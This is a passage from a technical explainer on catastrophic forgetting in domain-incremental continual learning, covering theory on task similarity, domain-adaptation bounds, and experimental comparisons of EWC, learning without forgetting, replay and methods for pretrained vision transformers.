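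Their explanation closely resembles the linear derivation. They freeze the network's internal features after the first task and let only the last layer learn. The output for an old input x then changes by

Δf(x) = −η · Σ over new inputs x′ of Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

Here Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the features of x and x′, and ∂L/∂f(x′) measures how far the model's answer for x′ is from the correct one. The output for x doesn't change if the features of x are orthogonal to those of the new inputs, or if the model already answers the new inputs correctly. These two conditions correspond to angles of 90° and 0° in the linear model.

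The overlap in features depends on what the network has learned to tell apart, which can differ from what people would call similar. When Ramasesh and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish two objects, such as ships and trucks, learning a second pair of objects caused less forgetting than learning a pair of animals. The network had not been trained to separate animals from objects, so its features for them overlapped. When the first task included both animals and objects, the second task caused the most forgetting in the classes that resembled its own. Adding an "other" category of miscellaneous images to the first task helped the network give new images different features and reduced forgetting.

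"Similarity" can also refer to the inputs or to the rule that connects them to answers. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Sorting them into odd and even, and then into "up to 4" and "above 4", can use the same features but needs a different final step, or readout. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derives a formula that includes both kinds of similarity:

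retention = 1 − ρₐ² · (ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1)

Here ρₐ is the correlation between the two tasks' input features, and ρ_b the correlation between their readouts. Retention is 1 if the model has forgotten nothing and 0 if it is no better at the first task than before learning it.

When the labels keep their meaning, ρ_b = 1 and the formula for retention simplifies to 1 − ρₐ²(1 − ρₐ)², which is lowest at ρₐ = 0.5, where it equals 0.94. If the inputs are familiar but the outputs are unrelated to the old ones (ρₐ = 1, ρ_b = 0), retention is −1, so the model does worse than if it had never learned the first task. Hiratani found a similar contrast on a version of permuted MNIST, where scrambling the pixels left retention high but changing the rule drove it below chance.

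According to this theory, a model should lose at most 6% of what it had learned when only the domain changes. Real networks often lose far more. The linear models show how forgetting can happen without any conflict and why it can peak at intermediate similarity, but they poorly predict how much real networks forget.

The peak in forgetting at intermediate task similarity depends on having many spare weights. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) keeps the labels fixed and rotates the inputs in a random fraction α of their dimensions. With many spare weights, worst-case expected forgetting (suitably scaled) is α²(1 − α)², which peaks at α = 0.5 and returns to zero at α = 1. With just enough weights to fit one task, it is 2α, so forgetting is greatest when the tasks are least similar. The same interaction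 appeared in neural networks trained on permuted images.

The second case is arguably not forgetting. With no spare weights, each task has exactly one perfect solution, and the rotation generally makes the two solutions different, in which case no linear model can fit both tasks. Goldfarb and colleagues note that a shared solution exists with high probability once there are at least twice as many weights as independent directions in the data.

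Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study models that see each example only once. Their upper bound on forgetting never falls as tasks become more dissimilar, and they report consistent trends in neural networks. They acknowledge that a bound of this form can't show a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity. They measure dissimilarity as the distance between the tasks' best weights, which would be zero at every angle in the linear example because A and B share the weights w*.

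### Can a large shift protect old skills?

Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, seem to confirm that domain shift can reduce forgetting. They compared ordinary class-incremental learning with a version where each task brings a new visual style as well as new classes. Across six methods and two datasets, the change of style reduced forgetting in ten of twelve comparisons. For iCaRL, a method that stores old examples, forgetting on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) fell from 59.4 points to 26.0.

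With the change of style, the features of different tasks formed more clearly separated clusters, and for most methods the tasks had fewer heavily changed weights in common. This fits the idea that distant inputs interfere less. But shared weights can't fully explain the drop in forgetting. For one method, DER, the measured overlap was the same with and without the change of style, yet forgetting on CIFAR-100 fell from 40.3 points to 0.5 with it.

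Less forgetting didn't always mean a better model. Average accuracy fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, partly because the unusual styles were harder to learn, and a model that learned less has less to forget. But Chen and Zhou found that accuracy on the first task alone held up better. L2P was the exception, with more forgetting on both datasets. It freezes a pretrained network and trains only a small set of added inputs called prompts.

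This supports the same claim about domain-incremental learning only indirectly. When every task has its own classes and its own style, the style narrows down the possible classes. For example, a sketch must belong to one of the classes that the model learned from sketches. With a fixed output space, an image in any style can belong to any of the classes.

Shi and Wang (2023) provide more direct evidence in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*. They fine-tuned networks on two sequences of 20 MNIST domains, with the same ten labels throughout. One sequence scrambled the pixels differently in each domain, and the other rotated the digits gradually, by about 9° per domain. Forgetting was 27.5 points for the scrambled digits and 52.3 for the rotated ones, although joint training reached over 96% accuracy on both. The abrupt, unrelated changes therefore caused less forgetting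 than the gradual ones, as in the ten-domain calculation. But the sequences differ in other ways, so the size of each shift may not be the only cause.

### Which layers change?

Ramasesh and colleagues also examined where in the network forgetting happens. In one test, which closely resembles domain-incremental learning, the labels are broad categories such as "aquatic mammals", and the examples change from dolphins to whales. They compared each layer's responses to the same images before and after the network learned the second task. The responses barely changed in layers near the input but changed a lot in layers near the output. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it.

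A change in a layer doesn't prove that the layer caused the forgetting. Resetting layers to their earlier values gives stronger evidence. In networks trained on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and then on the other five, resetting the highest layers restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest layers restored much less.

Results for large language models are less uniform. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) found the most drift in the middle layers when a model adapted to a new domain. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained different parts of a 28-layer language model on five tasks in sequence. Training only the first 23 layers taught the new tasks about as well as training all 28, and largely prevented forgetting. Training only the last five caused little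 forgetting, but the model learned very little.

The multimodal experiment agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues that changes in the late layers do much of the damage. It differs on where useful learning happens, since their image classifiers could learn a second task with the early layers frozen. The multimodal model was also learning new skills such as counting, which is a bigger change than a new camera or hospital. No single layer is therefore a safe choice to freeze in every network. (Measurements of drift in pretrained vision models come later.)

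### Forgetting or incompatible domains?

When a model does badly on an old domain, the cause may be its training, or it may be that no single model could do well on both domains. A result from the theory of domain adaptation separates these possibilities. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit a classifier's error in one domain using its error in another. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, and writing the limit for a model h that has just trained on a new domain, it is

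error_old(h) ≤ error_new(h) + ½ · d(old, new) + λ

The first term is the model's error on the domain it has just seen. The second is a distance between the two input distributions. Two models of the type in use may disagree at different rates in the two domains, and half of d is the largest gap between those rates that any pair of models can produce. This distance doesn't depend on labels, so researchers can estimate a related distance by training a classifier to tell the domains apart.

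The last term is the lowest combined error that any single model h* of this type could reach:

λ = minimum over h of [error_old(h) + error_new(h)]

To prove the bound, start with the old domain, where the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than on the new domain. On the new domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their errors. Adding these terms gives the bound. If h errs on 3% of night images, half the distance is 10 points, and the best possible model, h*, errs on 2% of images in each domain, then h errs on at most 3 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 17% of day images.

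λ doesn't depend on the order of training, or on whether any model has been trained. If λ is small, a good model for both domains exists, so a large error on the old domain means that training failed to find or keep that model. If λ is large, even perfect memory of the old domain couldn't produce a model that is good on both. Conflicting labels set a minimum for both the error and λ. A network that is too small can also make λ large. For several domains, Ben-David and colleagues replace the training domain with a weighted mixture of domains, and the last term is then small only if one model suits both the whole mixture and the test domain.

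In practice, λ is hard to measure because doing so requires labels from every domain. Benchmarks have those labels, so training one model on all the domains together gives an estimate. If that model does well, a good shared model exists, but if it does badly, the domains may be incompatible or the training may have fallen short.

Shi and Wang compared joint training with fine-tuning on CORe50, which contains images of 50 household objects in 11 settings. Joint training reached 99.1% accuracy and fine-tuning 31.8%, so incompatible domains can explain less than one point of fine-tuning's 68-point error. They also used an artificial dataset, HD-Balls, in which each of 20 domains has its own boundary between two classes. Joint training reached 91.1% on it and fine-tuning 52.3%, so up to nine points of fine-tuning's error may have been unavoidable.

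The bound says nothing about what the model learned earlier. It would hold equally for a network that had never seen a day image. Shi and Wang adapt it to sequential training by comparing the new model h with the model H saved before the latest step:

error_old(h) ≤ disagreement_new(h, H) + ½ · d(old, new) + error_old(H)

This version of the bound no longer involves the best possible model, and it replaces λ with the error of the saved model, H, on the old domain. The first term can be computed from current data alone, so training can reduce it directly by keeping the new model's answers close to H's. But if H has already forgotten the old domain, its errors stay in the bound. We can't tell from this version whether a large error_old(H) comes from earlier forgetting or from incompatible domains.

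Their method, Unified Domain Incremental Learning (UDIL), combines this limit with two others that use a small store of old examples, and learns during training how much weight to give each. It also trains the network to produce similar features across domains, which reduces the distance term. With 500 stored images, it reached 82.1% on CORe50, against 78.6% for the next best method. On scrambled digits, it scored a fraction of a point below the best method, and Shi and Wang suspect those domains have too little in common for matching features to help.

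Matching features across domains can also increase error when label frequencies differ. If half of the day images contain a pedestrian but only a tenth of the night images do, a model whose features have identical distributions in both domains must predict "pedestrian" equally often in both. Its error rates on day and night images then add up to at least 40 percentage points, even if a model with unmatched features could classify every image correctly.

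Both bounds grow with the distance between domains, so neither can reproduce the low forgetting that sometimes follows a very large shift. They can also be too loose to predict error. When Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to product reviews, the distance term for some pairs of domains was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing between two labels. Their bound still had a similar shape to the measured error as the amount of data and the distance between domains changed.

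## How well do replay and regularisation prevent forgetting?

Plain fine-tuning causes forgetting because its loss is computed only on new data. Most remedies add a second term to that loss. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing the network's weights or outputs, while replay adds the error on stored or generated examples from earlier domains. Researchers usually compare new methods with three older, simpler ones: elastic weight consolidation, learning without forgetting, and experience replay.

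### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows learning on the weights that matter most for the old domain.

1. Train on the old domain and save the final weights θ*.
2. Give each weight i an importance F_i. This is the average, over the old inputs, of the squared derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to that weight (a diagonal entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix). If small changes to a weight barely affect the outputs, its importance is close to zero.
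3. Train on the new domain with the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ over i of F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value. F_i sets how strongly it pulls on weight i, and λ scales the pull on all the weights.

EWC prevents forgetting in the two-weight model from the previous section. Fine-tuning on B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), which made the model's answer for A wrong. Domain A's input was (1, 0), so EWC gives the first weight an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0. It therefore penalises changes to the first weight but not the second, and training on B ends at (1, 1), which gives the right answer for both domains.

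EWC needs no old examples once it has computed the importances, but it must store the old value and importance of every weight. For several domains, it can keep a separate penalty for each or merge them into one, since a sum of quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

EWC assumes that a good solution for the new domain lies close to the old one, which is more likely if the network has many spare weights. It also assumes that the old loss is bowl-shaped around θ* and that each weight affects it independently of the others. The last assumption is often false. If the old input is (0.71, 0.71), the output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged. EWC penalises that change as heavily as raising both by 0.1.

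### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, preserve the network's answers instead of its weights. Before training on the new domain, their method (LwF) runs the old network on the new images and records the probability it gives to each label. It then trains on the new labels and the recorded probabilities together:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) − λ · Σ over labels o of p_old(o|x) · log p_θ(o|x)

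The second term is smallest when the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one. Li and Hoiem first soften both sets of probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling each set to add up to 1. This turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%, so the less likely labels count for more.

LwF stores no old images and needs only a copy of the old network, or its recorded outputs, while training on the new domain. It relies on the new images being a reasonable sample of the old domain, though Li and Hoiem acknowledge that they may be a poor one. Preserving a network's outputs on night images doesn't guarantee that its outputs on sunny images will stay the same.

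Li and Hoiem designed Learning without Forgetting for new tasks with their own output layer, so the new labels and the old network's answers applied to different outputs. In domain-incremental learning, they apply to the same outputs and can conflict. Suppose a network trained on daytime images gives a pedestrian at night only a 30% probability of being a pedestrian, while the label is "pedestrian". If the loss gives equal weight to the label and the old network's unsoftened probabilities, it is lowest when the new network gives a probability of 65%, compared with 100% if it used the label alone.

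### Experience replay

Experience replay keeps a small store of old examples with their labels, called a buffer. Each training step draws one batch from the new domain and another from the buffer. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested in 2022, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) · L_new(θ) + (1 − 1/N) · L_buffer(θ)

where N is the number of domains so far. With two domains the terms have equal weight, and with five the new domain gets a fifth of the weight.

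The buffer term estimates the loss on the old domains directly, so a step that harms them raises the total loss. Replay needs no assumptions about which weights matter or how similar the domains are, but it does require a buffer that represents the old data well and permission to keep that data.

Replay can improve generalisation even with a tiny buffer. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found that replaying a single stored example per class raised final accuracy by between 7% and 17% on four benchmarks. They suggest that the new data act as a regulariser, which stops the network from fitting the stored examples too closely. Their networks were given the task identity of each test example, which made the setting easier than domain-incremental learning.

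How the buffer is filled also matters. Reservoir sampling admits the nth example with probability M/n, where M is the buffer's size, so every example seen so far has an equal chance of being in the buffer. It worked best in these experiments unless the buffer held fewer than three examples per class. With buffers that small, it sometimes discarded whole classes, and a fixed quota for each class worked better.

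### The 2022 comparison

Van de Ven and colleagues tested replay and regularisation under all three continual learning scenarios, using similar networks and training schedules in each. For Split MNIST, the network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 2,000 steps on each pair of digits. For Split CIFAR-100, they divided the 100 classes into ten sets of ten. The network had five convolutional layers, pretrained on a similar dataset and then frozen, followed by two trainable layers of 2,000 units.

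Experience replay could store 100 examples of each original class, about 1.7% of the training images in MNIST and 20% in CIFAR-100. The researchers tuned the strength of EWC's penalty with a grid search, and repeated each experiment 20 times for MNIST and 10 times for CIFAR-100. The table gives average final accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Split MNIST, task known | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental |
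|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 18.4 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 21.7 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 29.5 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 39.0 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 46.9 |

When the network knew the task, all three methods came close to joint training. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, EWC closed only about 8% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. LwF closed 29% and replay 87%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11%, 39% and 72%. (Random guessing would score 50% on the first benchmark and 10% on the second.)

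A network that is given the task identity has a separate output layer for each pair of digits, and training on later pairs doesn't change the output layers for earlier ones. In the domain-incremental version, every pair uses the same two outputs, so later training can change all the weights used for earlier pairs.

Split MNIST probably also makes LwF look worse than it would on natural domains. The benchmark assigns digits to labels arbitrarily, so an old network's prediction for an unfamiliar digit is close to meaningless and preserving it has little value.

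The comparison included more elaborate ways to use stored examples. A-GEM changes a training step only if the step would raise the loss on the buffer. It scored 87.7% on Split MNIST and 20.5% on CIFAR-100, well below ordinary replay with the same buffer. FROMP, which preserves the old network's outputs on stored images, scored 84.9% on Split MNIST, above LwF, which uses only new images, but below ordinary replay.

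### Later checks on the 2022 results

Later studies have repeated parts of this comparison, mostly outside the domain-incremental scenario. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) also tested EWC and a replay method on Split MNIST, but only in the task- and class-incremental versions.

EWC's scores depend on how researchers compute the importances. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing them, with 30 runs each, on benchmarks where the network knew the task. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, while the shortcut in popular software libraries gave 83.4%. The best value of λ also differed by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper can work badly. The 2022 comparison used the exact calculation, so the shortcut can't explain EWC's low scores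 there.

The importance measure itself may be the problem. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a corrected version, which raised accuracy from 32.8% to 63.8% in a class-incremental test. It also beat iCaRL, which scored 58.6% with 20 stored images per class. This result is a good reason not to treat the 2022 figures as the limit of what regularisation can do, but the test didn't measure how the correction performs when only the domain changes.

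### From BDD100k to Cityscapes

Street scenes are a less artificial test because a car or pedestrian keeps its ordinary meaning. Kalb and colleagues trained networks on BDD100k, which has varied weather and lighting, and then on the daytime city streets of Cityscapes. They measured mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The score is the average over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

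| Network | Training | BDD100k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ERFNet, 1.2 million weights) | Joint | 53.9 | 64.3 |
| Small | Fine-tuning | 31.1 | 68.7 |
| Large (DeepLabV3, 39 million weights) | Joint | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Large | Fine-tuning | 53.0 | 71.1 |

The small network ended 22.8 points below joint training on BDD100k, and the large one 6.6 points below. Kalb and colleagues conclude that small networks are far more susceptible to forgetting. Size is a plausible cause, but the two networks also differ in design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

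They then tested the remedies on the small network.

| Method | BDD100k | Cityscapes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.1 | 68.7 | 49.9 |
| EWC | 34.4 | 67.0 | 50.7 |
| LwF | 39.3 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Replay, 32 images | 42.8 | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| Replay, 64 images | 44.6 | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| Joint training | 53.9 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

(The paper prints a mean of 44.0 for LwF, which doesn't match its two scores.)

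LwF preserved performance on BDD100k better than EWC did, but it lost almost eight points on Cityscapes. Kalb and colleagues attribute this loss to the old model's predictions contradicting the new labels. Replaying 32 of the 7,000 original training images (under 0.5%) recovered about half of the loss on BDD100k without reducing performance on Cityscapes. Adding LwF to replay lowered the mean to 52.6.

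The comparison somewhat favours replay, because the regularised networks used a much lower learning rate and frozen normalisation layers. But plain fine-tuning had the same restrictions, and neither EWC nor LwF improved on fine-tuning's mean score by as much as one point.

### Does regularisation do better elsewhere?

A newer and larger network shows much the same trade-off. In *MILE*, Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026) trained a model on Cityscapes, then BDD100k, then a set of Indian driving scenes. Fine-tuning ended with scores of 55.5 on Cityscapes and 73.5 on the Indian scenes. EWC scored 59.8 and 67.5, and a method that, like LwF, matches the old model's outputs scored 64.2 and 64.3. Each gain on the oldest domain came with a loss on the newest. Averaged over all three domains, fine-tuning scored 59.8, EWC 59.9 and output matching 60.8, against 64.6 for joint training. The paper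 didn't test replay.

*Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri, 2026) examines EWC in more detail. "Replay" in the title refers to an attack that plays back a recording of someone's voice to fool a device. The study used four acoustic environments as domains, including a moving car, and tested all 24 possible orders with five runs each. EWC reduced forgetting from 18.8 points to 10.2, but average error at the end fell only from 24.1% to 23.6%.

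EWC reduced forgetting by 8.6 points compared with fine-tuning, but final error on the three earlier environments, calculated from the averages, was only about 2.7 points lower. Error on the last environment was 6.2 points higher. Much of the reduction in forgetting came from learning each environment less well initially, which left less to forget.

The order of the environments affected average error more than the choice of method did. Average error was 28% to 33% when the car came last and 19% to 21% when an indoor lounge came last. EWC helped most when the car came last, with an error of about 28%, compared with 32% to 33% for the other methods.

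*NIRANTAR* (2025), a study of speech data, concludes that regularisation is well suited to domain-incremental learning, while replay with a buffer of just 3% does much better when new languages arrive. Replay is therefore not always the best method, but it clearly outperforms EWC and LwF in the experiments that compare them on images.

### Is storage really the problem?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues rejected replay in 2016 because the stored data would grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) still lists storage as a drawback of replay, along with privacy concerns and old images that can't be kept.

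For many systems, storing examples takes little memory. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calculates that 20,000 uncompressed images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, take up about 3 gigabytes. Methods without a buffer also use memory. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, which would take about 312 megabytes for Kalb and colleagues' large network and less than 10 megabytes for their small one. Their 32 stored images would take about 200 megabytes uncompressed. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) found that methods that save copies of the model can need much more memory than those that save examples.

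Compute usually costs more than storage. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that real systems are short of processing time rather than storage, and that most continual learning methods need more computation than a realistic budget allows. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) report in *Forget Forgetting* that renting a machine with eight A100 processors can cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month. A terabyte would hold more than six million of those uncompressed images.

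### Why not retrain on everything?

If storage is cheap, an operator could keep all the data and retrain from scratch whenever a new domain arrives. Suppose there are ten domains of equal size, and training on one takes one unit of compute. Fine-tuning on each domain in turn takes 10 units. Replay takes 19 units if each batch of new data comes with an equal batch of old data, because every domain after the first takes twice as much compute. Retraining on all the data after each domain arrives takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units.

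For a small hospital model, 55 units may take a few hours, in which case retraining is the obvious choice. For a large language model, retraining may be infeasible. Replay is most useful between these extremes, where an operator can keep old data but can't practically train on all of it each time.

Cho and colleagues tested replay on CIFAR-100, with ten classes arriving at a time. They varied the share of old data kept in the buffer and compared ordinary replay with a network retrained from scratch on the same data.

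| Share of old data kept | Replay | Retraining from scratch | Weight Space Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.6 | 46.2 | 52.2 |
| 20% | 66.1 | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| 40% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 73.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 80% | 75.7 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

Replay was more accurate than retraining with up to 40% of the old data, but less accurate with 60% or more. With large buffers, the network's reduced ability to learn new classes became a bigger problem than forgetting. Cho and colleagues conjecture that when most of the training data are old, each new task changes the mixture so little that the network keeps reusing its old features. Resetting the weights before each task let the network learn normally again.

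The paper's own method, Weight Space Consolidation, is a version of that reset that needs less computation. Early in each new task, it finds the 80% of weights that the training signal affects least and moves them halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the rest of training. Training takes about as long as with ordinary replay, whereas FOSTER, a more elaborate method that enlarges the network, took four to five times as long.

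These results come from class-incremental learning, where a network also needs old examples to learn how old and new classes differ. A fixed output space removes that need, so smaller buffers may be enough. The street-scene experiment suggests this, but it had only two domains.

### When the old data can't be kept

Keeping old data for replay can be illegal, even when storage is cheap. Neri left replay out of the speech benchmark for this reason. European data protection law treats a voice recording as personal and biometric data, and keeping it for the whole life of a model conflicts with the law's limits on storage and with the right to erasure.

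King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, moved models from one large hospital to smaller hospitals in four regions of the United States. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital and length of stay. Combining elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with replay worked better than either method alone, but replay needs patient records, and privacy rules restrict their transfer.

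EWC could in principle avoid transferring patient records, since the first hospital could compute the importance of each weight itself and send those values with the model. King and colleagues, though, computed them from the same buffer of patient records that supplied the replayed examples.

Another option is to generate the old data. In the 2022 comparison, replaying digits from a generative model raised accuracy on Split MNIST to 95.6%, slightly above replay with real digits. The same approach scored 20.5% on the photographs of CIFAR-100, barely better than fine-tuning, because the generative model handled more complex images poorly.

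Language models are better suited to generating replay data, since they already produce the kind of data they train on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that adding a model's own generated text to later training completely removed forgetting in a small experiment. Keeping the model's output probabilities close to their old values on that text, which combines replay with the idea behind LwF, worked slightly better than ordinary training on it. Neither method requires storing the original documents, but a model that has memorised private text may still reproduce it in the replayed data.

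## Do pretrained models still forget earlier domains?

If an operator can't keep old data, another option is to start from a network that already has useful features. A pretrained vision model learns these features from a large, general image collection, such as ImageNet, before training on the first domain. Most of these models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and refine those lists through a stack of layers. The layers produce a feature vector that summarises the image, and a small classifier turns this vector into a label.

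Researchers usually test these models on four benchmarks.

- DomainNet has about 586,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles (QuickDraw), photographs and sketches.
- CORe50 has video frames of 50 household objects, filmed in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting.
- Office-Home has 15,500 images of 65 kinds of object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
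- CDDB-Hard asks whether an image is real or fake. Its five domains are different sources of fakes, and they range from about 10,500 images to 440.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on each benchmark, with the domains in five different orders. They also tested a frozen network that classifies an image by comparing its features with the stored average for each class. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

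| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Frozen network with class averages | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 28.2 | 44.1 | 76.3 |
| CORe50 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 96.3 |
| Office-Home | 76.2 | 75.7 | 87.9 |
| CDDB-Hard | 50.1 | 63.4 | 93.4 |

(The paper's summary table swaps two fine-tuning figures for DomainNet. The 28.2 here is the mean of the final accuracies it lists for each order. Joint training used a slightly different version of the pretrained network.)

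Pretrained models still forget earlier domains. On CDDB-Hard, the fine-tuned network ended up no better than chance. Freezing the network keeps its features from changing, but features learned from general photographs aren't good enough for classifying doodles or detecting fake images. The methods below try to adapt the network without overwriting what it has learned.

### One module per domain

*S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022) keeps a separate small module for each domain.

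1. Freeze the pretrained network.
2. For each new domain, train a prompt (a few vectors that enter the network along with the image's patches) and a classifier, then freeze both.
3. Run the domain's training images through the network without a prompt, group their features into five clusters, and store the centre of each cluster.
4. For a test image, find the nearest stored centre and use the prompt and classifier of that domain.

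Later training can't damage an earlier module. Accuracy on an old domain can still fall, because each new domain adds centres, and images from the old domain may be matched to those instead.

SOYO, which Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Boosting Domain Incremental Learning*, trains the selector instead of relying on the nearest centre. This amounts to replay for the selector alone, which can learn to distinguish domains using artificial features instead of old images. SOYO draws these features from a statistical model of each domain, as Oh, Kong and Shin (2026) explain in *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*.

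If the selector sends a doodle of a bicycle to the module for photographs, that module can still output "bicycle", because every module has the same 345 labels, but it is more likely to be wrong. The overall loss in accuracy is roughly the share of images misrouted times the drop in accuracy on those images. For example, if the selector misroutes 10% of images, and accuracy on them is 50% instead of the 80% their own modules would achieve, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points.

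Oh and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when an image goes to the wrong module by running every module on every test image. On DomainNet, SOYO's modules averaged 33.1% accuracy on domains that came before their own, 37 points below those domains' own modules. A simple selector that needed no training misrouted 11.9% of DomainNet images. A 37-point drop on 11.9% of images suggests an overall loss of about 4.4 points, but the actual loss was at most 2.6 points for any set of modules they tested. As Muralidhara and colleagues argued for street scenes, choosing the wrong module does less harm when the two domains look alike.

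The modules caused more errors than the selector did. Even when every image went to its own domain's module, S-Prompts and SOYO misclassified 11% to 31% of images, depending on the benchmark. *Language as an Anchor* also found that better selection helped only a little. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, final accuracy was 75.0% with a selector that identified the domain 74.0% of the time and 77.6% with another that identified it 95.9% of the time.

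Choosing the wrong module does less harm when the modules have more in common. Oh and colleagues start each module as a copy of the previous one. On CDDB-Hard, later modules then averaged 82.1% accuracy on earlier sources, compared with 59.4% for modules trained independently. With the simple selector, copying raised final accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any benchmark, because few images went to a later module. With a much weaker selector, fitted on two images per domain, the gain was 1.7 to 4.4 points.

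### Merging tuned networks

DUCT, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids a separate selector by combining the domains in one network.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on the new domain.
2. Add part of the resulting change to a merged network: merged_new = merged_old + 0.5 · s · (tuned − pretrained). The factor s measures how similar the domain's average class features are before and after tuning.
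3. Retrain the new domain's classifier on the merged network's features.
4. Adjust the old classifiers. Without old images, DUCT estimates each one from the new classifiers for similar classes, then averages this estimate with the old version.

At test time, the merged network gives each class one score per domain, and the highest score determines the label.

If a weight starts at 1.0, and tuning moves it to 1.4 on domain A and 0.8 on domain B, merging with s = 1 gives 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both domains affect the merged value, whereas plain fine-tuning does nothing to keep the weight near the value that suited A. But when two domains change a weight in opposite directions, the merged value may not suit either domain.

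In an experiment on CDDB-Hard, the frozen network reached 63.4% accuracy. Merging raised this to 74.2%, and adding the similarity factor and the two classifier steps raised it to 82.4%.

*Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent such conflicts during training. It adds together small modules for all domains and removes the part of each new update that lies along directions important to the old domains. This resembles the 90° case in the linear model, where training on one domain left the other's answers unchanged. The method has no access to old images, so it estimates the important directions by running new images through the old modules. The estimate may miss directions that matter only for old images.

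### Protecting what has drifted most

*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, by Kong, Oh and Shin, freezes the pretrained network and trains a small encoder on top of it. Changes to the encoder can still harm old domains, so the method measures how far each class has moved and protects those that have moved most.

1. Make two summaries of each image. The "target" gives most weight to the patches with the highest attention in the pretrained network, which usually show the object. The "context" uses the opposite weights and mostly describes background and style.
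2. Train the encoder to place each target close to the average for its class, called a prototype. Train a second small network, the predictor, to predict an image's target from its context.
3. After each domain, store the average target and average context for every class, but no images.
4. Before the next domain, save each class's encoded prototype as a fixed anchor.
5. While training on the new domain, pass the stored contexts through the current encoder and predictor. The drift of class c from domain s is δ(s, c) = 1 − cos(prediction, anchor), which is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction.
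6. Add a penalty on drift to the loss, with more weight on classes that have drifted further. When updating the prototypes, give less weight to domains with high drift.

On DomainNet, the penalty weights each class by the square of its drift, so a class with drift 0.3 gets nine times the weight of one with drift 0.1.

Removing the penalty raised forgetting on DomainNet from 4.1 points to 14.5 and lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%. The evidence for weighting classes by their drift is more mixed. When all classes had equal weights, accuracy was 58.3% at the same overall penalty strength and 61.5% at a third of that strength. The second result is close to the 61.8% reached with drift-based weights, but forgetting was 9.9 points rather than 4.1.

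### The November 2026 comparison

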